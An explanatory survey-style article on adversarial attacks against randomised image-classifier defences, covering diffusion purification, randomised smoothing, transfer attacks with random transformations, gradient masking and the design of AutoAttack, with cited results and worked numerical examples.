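The "no error allowed" columns count an image as broken if any of ten purifications fails at any step of the attack. This measure is appropriate when the attacker can resubmit the same image until it works, as a spammer can.

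Faulty gradients explain this resistance better than averaging does. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that averaging over all purifications misleads the attack, so it concentrated on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reran this method with corrected gradients and compared it with plain averaging under majority vote. It left DiffPure with 38.28% accuracy, a difference of three images, and GDMP with 25.39%, almost nine points worse for the attack. Correcting the gradients doesn't always improve on a good approximation, however. With a single purification, the corrected attack left DiffPure with 48.05% after ten steps, close to what Lee and Kim had reached with their shortened process.

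Kassis and colleagues got the lowest scores with a different kind of perturbation, spreading smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. The purifier's noise hides these changes less easily than sharp changes to single pixels. The attack left both defences with between 0% and 3.13% accuracy, even under majority vote. It limits a measure of visible difference instead of the largest pixel change, so these figures aren't directly comparable with results for a budget of 8/255.

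With a majority vote over purifications, DiffPure still gives partial protection at the usual pixel budgets, scoring 39.45% on CIFAR-10 and 29.69% or 32.81% on ImageNet, depending on the classifier. Higher scores have been reported for newer purifiers. *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise and reports 44.23% on ImageNet, a record for both purification and adversarial training. *TARO* repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target that combines several noise levels. Its tests show that an attack can make such a defence look much more robust than it is if the attack does not differentiate through these adjustments, which requires second derivatives. Given the record of the past four years, stronger attacks may well lower these scores.

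Independent checks are scarce because they take so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a weakened purifier with only nine denoising steps that ran for two days on two A100 GPUs. Simpler random defences take much less computation to test and break. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. When the defence was added Gaussian noise, an attack designed with knowledge of the defence lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 12.1% by averaging over only two draws per step.

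### Does the randomness itself add robustness?

A defence can score well under a competent attack and still protect fewer images than no defence. Gao and colleagues show this with a classifier that takes a single number x as input instead of an image. The labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and x follows a normal distribution centred on its label with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier predicts +1 whenever x is above zero. The attacker can shift x by up to ε = 0.5.

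Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Without a defence, the classifier labels Φ(1) = 84.1% of points correctly, and Φ(0.5) = 69.1% remain correct under the worst shift.

The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1 to x before classification. The values for the two labels now centre on 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of √2. Since the threshold is still zero, the classifier gets half of the −1 points wrong. Its accuracy is (Φ(2/√2) + Φ(0))/2 = 71.1% before the attack and (Φ(1.5/√2) + Φ(−0.5/√2))/2 = 60.9% after it.

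Training on the shifted, noisy data moves the threshold to 1. Accuracy then rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0% without an attack and is Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8% under attack. If the defence also takes a majority vote over many draws, the noise cancels out and the classifier behaves exactly like the undefended one.

| Classifier | Correct before attack | Still correct after attack | Share of correct points that survive |
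|---|---|---|---|
| Defence without training | 71.1% | 60.9% | 86% |
| Defence with training | 76.0% | 63.8% | 84% |
| No defence, or majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82% |

The last column excludes points that were wrong before the attack, which makes the untrained defence look best. By the share of all points that end up correct, the order is reversed. Out of 1,000 points, the attack causes 150 errors in the undefended classifier and 102 in the untrained defence, but the defence had already lost 130 correct answers by itself. Part of its claimed benefit comes from having fewer correct answers left to attack.

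Gao and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and invariance, where a model is invariant if the defence's random changes do not affect its predictions. They prove that in this setting, as invariance rises, the defence provides strictly less robustness, measured among correctly classified points. They saw the same pattern on Imagenette with up to six of BaRT's transformations. Training the network on transformed images raised its accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but the attack then succeeded on nearly every image. The effect was milder with Gaussian noise.

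The example starts from the best possible classifier, so noise can only hurt it. A real network may have irregular decision boundaries that training on noise can improve. The proof therefore does not rule out that randomness can help, but it shows why the share of correctly classified images that survive an attack is not enough to demonstrate that it does.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, uses noise to prove a guarantee instead of to obstruct an attack. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and let p be above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with a Euclidean length below

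R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The proof rests on how much two normal distributions overlap. Moving the image by a distance r can lower p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) at worst, and this stays above one half as long as r is smaller than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

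In the one-number example, suppose a point is at x = 0.8 and the noise has mean 0 and σ = 1. A noisy copy lands above zero with probability Φ(0.8) = 78.8%, so the radius is 0.8, exactly the distance to the threshold. Voting adds no robustness here, but it lets us measure the existing robustness without knowing where the threshold is.

The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones not yet invented. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which no attack can provide. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that no certified defence had been practical on ImageNet before smoothing. The defender cannot compute p exactly for a deep network and instead estimates it from a large sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender chooses.

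Kassis and colleagues object that certification can take thousands of samples per image and covers only small Euclidean changes. Attack budgets in this field can exceed the second limit. A corner of the CIFAR-10 box with ε = 8/255 lies √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74 from the original image, well outside a radius of 0.64, which guarantees the label only for boxes up to about ε = 2.9/255. More noise can extend the radius, but only if the network still recognises the noisy images often enough to keep p high.

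## Do random image transformations help attacks transfer to defended models?

The attacks on randomised defences used the defended model's weights, but a transfer attacker has only a surrogate's. Raising the surrogate's loss is useful only if the target's loss rises too. Random transformations make that more likely. They help a great deal against undefended networks and some older defences, but very little against adversarial training at the usual budget.

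### Fitting the surrogate too closely

An attack that fools the surrogate more often can fool the target less often. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked a ResNet-152 surrogate with ε = 15/255, using 5,000 ImageNet images that all their test networks classified correctly. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 75.2% of images and an undefended Inception v3 on 34.4%. An iterative version, which is PGD without a random start, fooled the surrogate on 99.1% but Inception v3 on only 20.8%.

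Xie and colleagues compare this to overfitting. A network can memorise its training images instead of learning what they have in common, and an iterative attack can climb a peak in the surrogate's loss that no other network shares. A standard remedy in training is data augmentation, such as cropping, resizing or rotating the images at random. Their attack, known as diverse inputs, uses the same remedy. At each step it

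1. resizes and pads the current image at random, with probability p, in almost the same way as the defence that Xie's group had proposed a year earlier,
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels, through the resizing, and
3. takes an ordinary sign step on the original image and clips the result to the box.

With T for the random transformation, the update is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L(T(x), y)) )

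The attacker submits x, not the resized copy, so the transformation affects only the direction of each step. Unlike EOT, the attack uses one random transformation per step, and the target might not transform its images.

The attack works best with momentum, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced for transfer. Momentum scales each gradient to the same total size and adds it to a running sum g:

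g ← μg + ∇L(T(x), y) / ‖∇L(T(x), y)‖₁

x ← Π( x + α · sign(g) )

With μ = 1, earlier gradients keep their full weight, so the random draws partly average out over the run. The table gives success rates with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The two defended targets are networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained partly on single-step adversarial examples from other networks.

| Attack | Surrogate | Inception v3 | Inception v3, defended | Inception ResNet v2, defended |
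|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.2% | 34.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Iterative | 99.1% | 20.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Iterative, diverse inputs | 99.2% | 53.8% | 13.0% | 6.9% |
| Momentum | 99.0% | 50.1% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Momentum, diverse inputs | 99.2% | 78.9% | 35.2% | 19.0% |

Diverse inputs roughly doubled the momentum attack's success rate on the defended networks, though the attack still failed on most images. Attacks succeeded more often when they were built against six networks at once and tested on a seventh. With the defended Inception v3 as the seventh, the success rate was 22.8% with momentum alone and 44.6% with diverse inputs added. The six included other networks with the same kind of defence, which probably helped.

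### Averaging, variance tuning and mixing

Other attacks keep the momentum update and change only the gradient that goes into it:

| Method | Gradient used at step t |
|---|---|
| Momentum alone | ∇L(xₜ) |
| Diverse inputs | ∇L(T(xₜ)), with a new T each step |
| Noise averaging | mean of ∇L(xₜ + ξⱼ) over several noise draws ξⱼ |
| Variance tuning | ∇L(xₜ) + [mean of ∇L near xₜ₋₁ − ∇L(xₜ₋₁)] |
| Image mixing | mean of ∇L(xₜ + ηzⱼ) over several other images zⱼ |

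Noise averaging smooths out features of the surrogate's loss that are narrower than the noise. Variance tuning adds a correction to the gradient, equal to the average gradient around a point minus the gradient at that point. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) uses the correction from the previous step. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of over a hundred transfer attacks, write the formula with the correction from the current step instead. The gradient at the current image then cancels, leaving plain noise averaging. The original version differs from plain noise averaging only because the image has moved between steps.

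Admix, an image-mixing attack, adds a random picture from another class, scaled by a small weight η, to the original image. It keeps the original image's label y, so it has to find a direction that still raises the loss when features of another class are present.

### Why a random first step does the opposite

The random first step in R+FGSM made the attack stronger on every surrogate it was computed on, but weaker on other networks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues tested the single-step attack with and without the random step on 20 pairs of different ImageNet networks, with ε = 16/256. The random step lowered the target's error rate in all 20 pairs, by 0.5 to 9.7 percentage points.

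The largest drop was for examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 and tested on the standard one, whose error rate fell from 36.4% to 26.7%. The standard network mislabels 22.0% of unchanged images, so about two-thirds of the attack's effect disappeared. The random step had also helped the white-box attack most when the adversarially trained Inception v3 was the surrogate. The gradient half a step away evidently exposed a weakness that other networks did not share.

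A random first step uses up part of the perturbation budget, on a surrogate just as in any white-box attack. The random transformations in diverse inputs affect only the gradient, so the whole budget is left for the direction they produce.

As an invented example, suppose the target's loss is equally steep in every pixel value, and the surrogate's gradient is that slope plus noise that varies from point to point, with a standard deviation twice the slope. The last column gives the rise in the target's loss as a share of the largest possible rise.

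| Attack | Pixel values with the right sign | Budget that follows the gradient | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient at the image | 69% | all | 38% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient | 69% | half | 19% |
| Average of ten nearby gradients | 94% | all | 89% |

Averaging the surrogate's gradient over nearby points helps because its noise differs between them. If the error were the same everywhere near the image, averaging would not reduce it.

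An iterative attack can undo a bad random start if its steps add up to a long enough distance. Transfer attacks often use ten steps of ε/10, for a total of ε. A pixel value that starts at the wrong edge of the box can then get no further than its original value.

### The 2017 competition

In 2017 Google Brain organised a public contest at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which teams attacked defences they had not seen (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). Each attack was a program that received an image and a perturbation budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255, and it could not query the defences. In the final round, the organisers tested 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences on 5,000 new images.

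The momentum attack won both attack tracks. Its untargeted version ran for ten steps on eight networks at once and fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for FGSM. The organisers ranked defences by average accuracy, and after the contest they also calculated each one's accuracy against its worst attack:

| Defence | Rank | Average score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
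| Learned denoiser (TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding (iyswim) | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random perturbation (Rafael Moraes) | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Baseline network | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence uses a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations from images. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the training covered 14 kinds of attack. The defence did very well against most of the submissions, but at least one attack fooled it on 88% of images. A real attacker would try to use that attack, so the average score is a poor measure of security.

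The other three rows use the same classifier, an Inception ResNet v2. The baseline is this network alone, and both randomised defences changed the image at random before passing it to the network. Tramèr and colleagues had released the network after the first round, so attackers could run white-box attacks on it, and some did. The random changes raised its worst-case accuracy from 1.9% to 25.2% with one defence and 53.6% with the other, presumably because those attacks were fitted too closely to the network alone.

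This is good evidence that randomness can protect against an attacker who doesn't expect it. It isn't evidence against one who does, because nobody could design an attack for Moraes's defence after seeing it. The resizing defence had such a test soon afterwards. Xie and colleagues rebuilt the three top-ranked defences and attacked them with the winning eight-network ensemble:

| Target | Momentum | Momentum, diverse inputs |
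|---|---|---|
| Learned denoiser | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| Third-placed defence | 46.6% | 64.4% |
| Average of three baseline networks | 97.1% | 94.5% |

The reported average over all six targets rose from 66.4% to 73.0%, but three of those targets, the baselines, were also among the eight surrogates. On the other three, the only real transfer targets, the average rose more, from 35.7% to 51.4%.

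The attacker knew more about some of these three defences than others. The ensemble contained the classifier behind the resizing defence, and diverse inputs used nearly the same random transformation, so the attack on that defence was close to a white-box attack with one EOT sample per step. The third-placed defence applies JPEG compression, rotation, shifts and zooms, so the 18-point gain against it is better evidence that random resizing helps against transformations the attacker has not copied. Xie and colleagues did not test Moraes's defence.

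### Current results on defended targets

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues attack a standard ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps. These are the error rates on two undefended targets, VGG-16 and a vision transformer (ViT), and four of the five defended ones. The denoiser won the competition.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarial training | Denoiser | Randomised smoothing | DiffPure |
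|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 13.3% |
| Diverse inputs | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 19.9% |
| Variance tuning | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
| Image mixing (Admix) | 79.9% | 32.5% | 41.8% | 50.7% | 30.1% | 20.7% |
| Several resized copies (DEM) | 93.1% | 48.2% | 45.5% | 74.8% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
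| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 88.9% |

Diverse inputs, variance tuning and mixing each produced more than twice the momentum attack's error rate on the denoiser, but only about one point more on the adversarially trained network. That network's error rate of roughly 40% doesn't show that it is vulnerable to these attacks, because the benchmark also counts images it mislabels without any attack. Even the plain iterative attack, which barely transfers to other targets, reaches 39.7%, so the perturbation probably doesn't cause most of these errors.

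DEM averages the gradient over several resized copies at each step, and it did better than diverse inputs on every target in the table. OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations and accumulates the resulting gradients. It is the only attack here that raised the adversarially trained network's error rate substantially, by 20 points over momentum. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradient computations per step, so both attacks may owe some of their advantage to extra computation. Wang and colleagues complain that many newer attacks do no better than variance tuning or DEM, because their developers compared them with weaker methods.

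The budget in these tests is four times the one RobustBench sets for ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used the smaller budget of 4/255 and counted only images whose label the attack changed. Its surrogate was a standard WideResNet-50, and both targets were adversarially trained. Square Attack and AutoAttack, which don't need a surrogate, are included for comparison.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
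|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1.68% | 0.56% |
| Diverse inputs | 2.20% | 0.85% |
| Variance tuning | 1.89% | 0.55% |
| Image mixing (Admix) | 2.68% | 0.87% |
| Square Attack | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 43.84% | 25.98% |

Random transformations still help a little, but all three methods succeed on fewer than 3% of images. Square Attack succeeds about six to ten times as often as the best of the three.

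Earlier, the variance tuning paper had reported a much higher average success rate, at least 90.1% on nine defences, when it combined the method with several surrogates and other transformations. That figure and the 1.89% above may both be correct, since the surrogates and targets were different. A high transfer rate on "defended models" therefore means little without the type of defence and the budget.

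### When the surrogate is robust too

Changing the surrogate can help more than transforming the image. When Djilani and colleagues replaced standard surrogates with adversarially trained ones, attack success rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points on robust targets but fell by 35.2 points on an undefended target. But the most robust surrogate isn't necessarily the best. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and found no consistent relation between a model's rank and how well attacks computed on it transferred to the others.

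Diverse inputs can do harm on a robust surrogate. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, attacked four undefended ImageNet networks with ε = 16/255 and changed only the surrogate and the use of random resizing:

| Surrogate | Momentum | Diverse inputs at every step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

They explain this by variance and bias. Resizing changes the direction of the gradient on any surrogate, which is a drawback. Averaging over resized copies removes noise, which helps only if there is noise to remove. On the standard network, the average of 20 resized gradients had about 6% of the variance of a single ordinary gradient. On the robust network, it had 138%, because resizing added more variation than averaging removed. The shift in direction was about equally large on both networks.

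The explanation fails for one surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained with a large budget of 8/255. Its gradients are about as noisy as a standard network's, so resizing should have helped, but it lowered the success rate by 6.6 points. Separating the transformation into its parts showed that resizing caused most of the drop on robust surrogates, at 9.7 points, compared with 2.3 for shifting the image.

Jiang and Chen's robust surrogate also outperformed the standard one against undefended targets, which seems to contradict Djilani and colleagues. The attack budget explains much of the difference. At 4/255, the two surrogates had similar success rates with momentum alone (34.9% and 32.5%), and diverse inputs raised the standard one's rate to 47.1%. The surrogate's training budget also matters. In a test against one undefended target at 16/255, a surrogate trained at 0.5/255 succeeded 88.4% of the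 time, compared with 44.4% for one trained at 8/255.

Most of these targets had no defence, and random resizing helped much less against the few that did. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, diverse inputs gained 13.0 points against an undefended transformer but only 1.1 to 1.3 against adversarially trained ResNet-50s. The harm diverse inputs do with robust surrogates may also be smaller against defended targets. With one robust surrogate on CIFAR-10, they lost 6.8 points against an undefended network and made no measurable difference against a robust one.

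## When does randomness fail to help an attack?

Random resizing weakened transfer attacks when the surrogate model's gradients had little noise to remove. In white-box attacks, random starts and restarts can likewise take more computation but fool hardly any more images. The cause matters because this can happen with a robust model or with one that another attack would break completely.

### Gradients that vanish across the whole box

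PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct label y. With zᵢ for the score of label i, the probabilities and the gradient of the loss are

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

∇L = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

The last sum runs over the wrong labels. When the network is very confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other pᵢ is almost 0, so every term in the sum is almost 0. PGD can still use a tiny gradient, because it keeps only the sign at each pixel. But in single precision, the usual format, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller becomes exactly zero. If the correct label's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 200, each wrong label has a probability of at most e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The computed gradient is then zero at every pixel, and PGD does not change the image.

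Large scores are not evidence of robustness. Multiplying a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its decisions, so its adversarial examples stay the same, but its cross-entropy gradient may become unusable.

A random start rarely helps, because it barely changes the scores. If the correct label leads by 200 at the original image, it probably leads by almost as much at every random start, and a run that begins on flat ground stays there. The chance of success per run is then close to zero, however many runs the attacker makes. Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 networks with this problem, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues:

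| Attack | Atzmon's network | Pang's network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.30% | 93.52% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, one run | 79.67% | 89.48% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, five runs | 78.94% | 85.58% |
| Auto-PGD, margin loss, five runs | about 40% | below 1% |
| Full AutoAttack | 40.22% | 0.00% |

Four extra runs lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 3.9 points, while changing the loss lowered it by about 39 and 85 points. On Atzmon's network, ordinary PGD from five starts left accuracy at 78.94%, the same as Auto-PGD, with all three step sizes tried, both with and without momentum, as one would expect if most images never moved.

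The zero gradient hid how robust each network was. Atzmon's network withstands these attacks on about 40% of images, and Pang's withstands them on none.

The simplest repair is to divide the scores by a constant before computing the loss. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, did this on Pang's network with a divisor of one million. The division lowered the network's accuracy under PGD from 90.2% to 12.9% with steps of ε/10, and from 90.2% to 2.5% with steps of ε/2. FAB, the attack that the paper introduces, lowered accuracy to 0.3% without the division. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the correct label's lead by the size of that lead's gradient, so any constant factor cancels.

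Dividing the scores worked less well in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, where Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the same defence and lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The starting accuracies in the two tests are so far apart that the tests must have differed in other ways too. A loss that matched how the network classifies images lowered accuracy to below 0.5%. The network compares an image's features with one fixed target vector per label and picks the label with the nearest vector, so the attack directly minimised the distance to each wrong label's vector.

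The size of the divisor may matter as well. With a very large one, all the probabilities become nearly equal, and the attack pushes every wrong label up by the same weight instead of concentrating on the most promising one. AutoAttack avoids the choice with its scaled margin loss, whose full name is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

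A factor common to all the scores cancels, as it does against random scaling, and so does a constant added to every score. The value lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the image correctly and turns positive once a wrong label has the highest score.

The ordinary margin loss, which is the numerator of the DLR loss, also contains no exponentials, and that was enough for the attack to work on both networks in the table. On Atzmon's network it did better than the untargeted DLR loss, which left accuracy between 44% and 57% depending on the step size. Across all the models Croce and Hein compared, however, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

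Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the cross-entropy loss but recalculate the divisor before every step from the current gap between the two highest scores. One 100-step run left Atzmon's network with 40.12% accuracy, compared with 79.12% for plain cross-entropy. On 14 other CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, the rescaled loss lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than plain cross-entropy did. On 13 of these, the resulting accuracy was within 0.4 points of RobustBench's figure, which takes at least 4,900 steps to compute.

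Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for Atzmon's network but less so for the others, because rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong label gets.

An evaluator can easily miss mild gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that biasing the cross-entropy loss during adversarial training caused subtle gradient masking, which was hard to detect without an attack that scales the classifier's scores.

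Restarts can become useful again once the gradient is repaired. One defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* combined several networks through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable. Its developers had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues removed the unstable steps and switched to the margin loss, which lowered accuracy to under 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels from five random starts and accepted a success at any step, which brought accuracy below 5%.

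### Gradients that mislead everywhere

A network can also have gradients of normal size that don't help PGD find adversarial examples. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced this effect by placing a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier whose weights were frozen. They trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

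The front end returns nearly the same image it receives, and it hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. It contains no rounding or compression, and it has a shortcut connection of the kind used to help gradients pass through a deep network. Even so, PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only 1 to 10 points on the 14 combinations of network and dataset tested, and by 4 points or less on 11 of them.

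They then bypassed the front end by taking the gradient of the bare classifier, a form of BPDA. With ten steps and five restarts, this reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3%. Nearly every image therefore had an adversarial example that PGD had missed from all five starting points. In the kinked loss that R+FGSM exploits, the gradient is misleading only near the original image, so one random step is enough to get past the problem. Here, random starts apparently couldn't reach any region where the gradient was more useful.

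Boytsov and colleagues checked that this was not another case of vanishing gradients. No gradient entries were infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% were below 0.01 in size, about the same as without the front end. However, the most extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger than usual.

Square Attack exposed the weakness of a single network at once. The team then built randomised ensembles of three networks. These are the accuracies for a small CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18, on 500 images:

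| Attack | One network | One network with front end | Random choice of three | Random choice of three with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five runs | 0% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% | 76% | 74% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | 3% | 5% | 66% | 64% |
| PGD bypassing the front end | – | 0% | – | 3% |

The front end and the random choice of network together stop both PGD and Square Attack. Of these two attacks, the front end alone stops only PGD, and the random choice alone stops only Square Attack. A search that compares two scores is unreliable when the scores may come from different networks, as it is when a defence adds noise. On ImageNet, choosing randomly among three plain networks gave no protection from Square Attack. The results were so close to those for one network that the three may have been copies of the same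 pretrained model.

The most misleading result came from an ensemble whose classifiers had some adversarial training, at 2/255. It kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack combined, with gradients averaged over 20 draws. Perturbations computed on the bare classifiers reduced its accuracy to 18.2%. Averaging could not help much because the gradient from each draw was already misleading.

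Averaging gradients also mattered in a test without front ends. PGD had broken the plain CIFAR-10 ensembles without averaging, apparently because networks of the same design share adversarial examples. Boytsov and colleagues therefore combined three different designs, again with adversarial training at 2/255. PGD with five restarts left this ensemble with 64% accuracy, although its members kept only 30% on average when attacked separately. AutoAttack with gradients averaged over the defender's random draws left 29%, so PGD's extra random starts had not made up for the lack of averaging.

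High accuracy at a very large perturbation budget helps identify this kind of failure. Some of the networks with front ends still appeared to classify images correctly at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the entire image. No classifier can be robust to that, so the attack must have failed.

### When little is left to find

More randomness sometimes doesn't help because the attack already fools the classifier on almost every image where this is possible. On an undefended network with good gradients, for example, one PGD run often fools the classifier on every image. On a defended network, the accuracy measured under the attack may already be close to the model's true robust accuracy, but proving this requires a guarantee that covers all attacks.

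Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network whose developers had verified that at least 93.32% of test images keep their correct label under every permitted change. Under AutoAttack, 93.96% were still classified correctly. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so no further attack, random or otherwise, could lower the measured 93.96% by more than 0.64 points, or 64 images in 10,000. Square Attack alone broke all but one of the images that the full AutoAttack broke.

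Accuracy under the developers' own attack was 96.38%, which by the same bound is at most 3.06 points above the true value. AutoAttack later lowered the measured accuracy by 2.42 points.

Without a certificate, small gains from restarts are weak evidence that few adversarial examples remain to be found. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at a perturbation budget of 8/255, going from one cross-entropy run of Auto-PGD to five lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The full AutoAttack lowered it by a further 0.5 to 3.8 points. These networks are substantially robust and PGD's gradients on them are informative, but the gains from restarts levelled off well before the attacks had found all the adversarial examples they could. In 2020, when Croce and Hein ran these tests, certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training at such budgets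 on CIFAR-10.

### Noise added to a finished perturbation

Randomness can also undo an attack's progress. Suppose PGD has moved a pixel value to the edge of the box, at +ε, and the attacker then adds uniform noise between −ε/4 and +ε/4. Half of the draws push the value outwards, and clipping returns it to +ε. The other half pull it inwards by ε/8 on average, so the average inward shift over all draws is ε/16. With noise between −ε and +ε, the average shift would be ε/4.

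If the loss is nearly linear and every pixel value sits at an edge, the smaller noise removes a sixteenth of the perturbation's effect. That is enough to restore the correct label when the attack has only barely changed it. Suppose the correct label leads by 10 on the original image and trails by 0.5 after the attack, a change of 10.5. The noise reduces that change to about 9.84, so the correct label leads again by about 0.16.

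More random draws barely help, because each draw's lost effect is summed over thousands of pixel values, so the total varies little between draws. For a CIFAR-10 image with equal gradient entries, a draw loses 6.25% of the effect on average, and the best of a million draws still loses about 5.5%.

Noise at the beginning of an attack is less harmful because later steps can repair it, but nothing follows noise at the end.

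Perturbations that stop at the decision boundary are especially fragile. If the boundary is nearly flat, noise pushes such a point back to the correct side about half the time. Croce and Hein omitted the FAB attack from three of their nine tests on randomised defences because even a slight variation in the classifier can undo its perturbations. One classifier with a weak random component kept 66.48% accuracy under FAB, compared with 7.19% under Auto-PGD.

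An attacker who can query the model should compare the images with and without the noise and keep the more effective one, so that unhelpful noise wastes only a query. If the attacker submits the noisy image unchecked, the model's accuracy may rise even though the defence is no stronger.

### Splitting the computation into short runs

Restarts also use gradient computations that could have made one run longer. If the runs are too short to reach a peak, more of them may achieve very little. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found this problem in the evaluation of a CIFAR-10 defence that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels. They improved the attack one change at a time, with ε = 0.01:

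| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs | 7% |

In the developers' tests, PGD tended to work better from the original image than from a random start. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε, which is half the width of the allowed range. If the gradient always points upwards, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the upper edge of the range. A pixel that starts at a random value ends on average 0.75ε above the original, so the random start reduces the effect on a linear loss by a quarter.

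The best way to divide a fixed amount of computation depends on how fast the chance of success grows with run length. Suppose a run of 250 steps fools the network on some image 40% of the time and a run of 50 steps only 2% of the time. Five short runs together have a 9.6% chance, so the single long run is far better. The short runs would be better if each succeeded more than about 10% of the time. That can happen when PGD reaches its peak early, and on the MemLoss model five runs of 40 steps slightly beat one run of 200.

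Longer runs also help Auto-PGD because they give it more steps to explore. It uses large steps to explore the box early in a run, then smaller ones to refine the best point it has found. In Croce and Hein's tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 25 to 1,000 steps, the loss rose more slowly in the longer runs but ended higher.

Against the defence in the table, PGD still failed on 7% of the images despite three starts, and running it beyond 250 steps made no difference. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then used an attack that begins at a heavily changed, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. This attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times on the remaining images reduced accuracy to zero.

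## How should a randomised attack be run and reported?

Tuning an attack to each defence takes time and skill, and evaluators who tune differently will report accuracies that are hard to compare. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid this tuning. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds.

### What AutoAttack runs

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
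|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 1, accepting any wrong label | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, scaled margin (DLR) loss | 9, one per target label | 100 steps |
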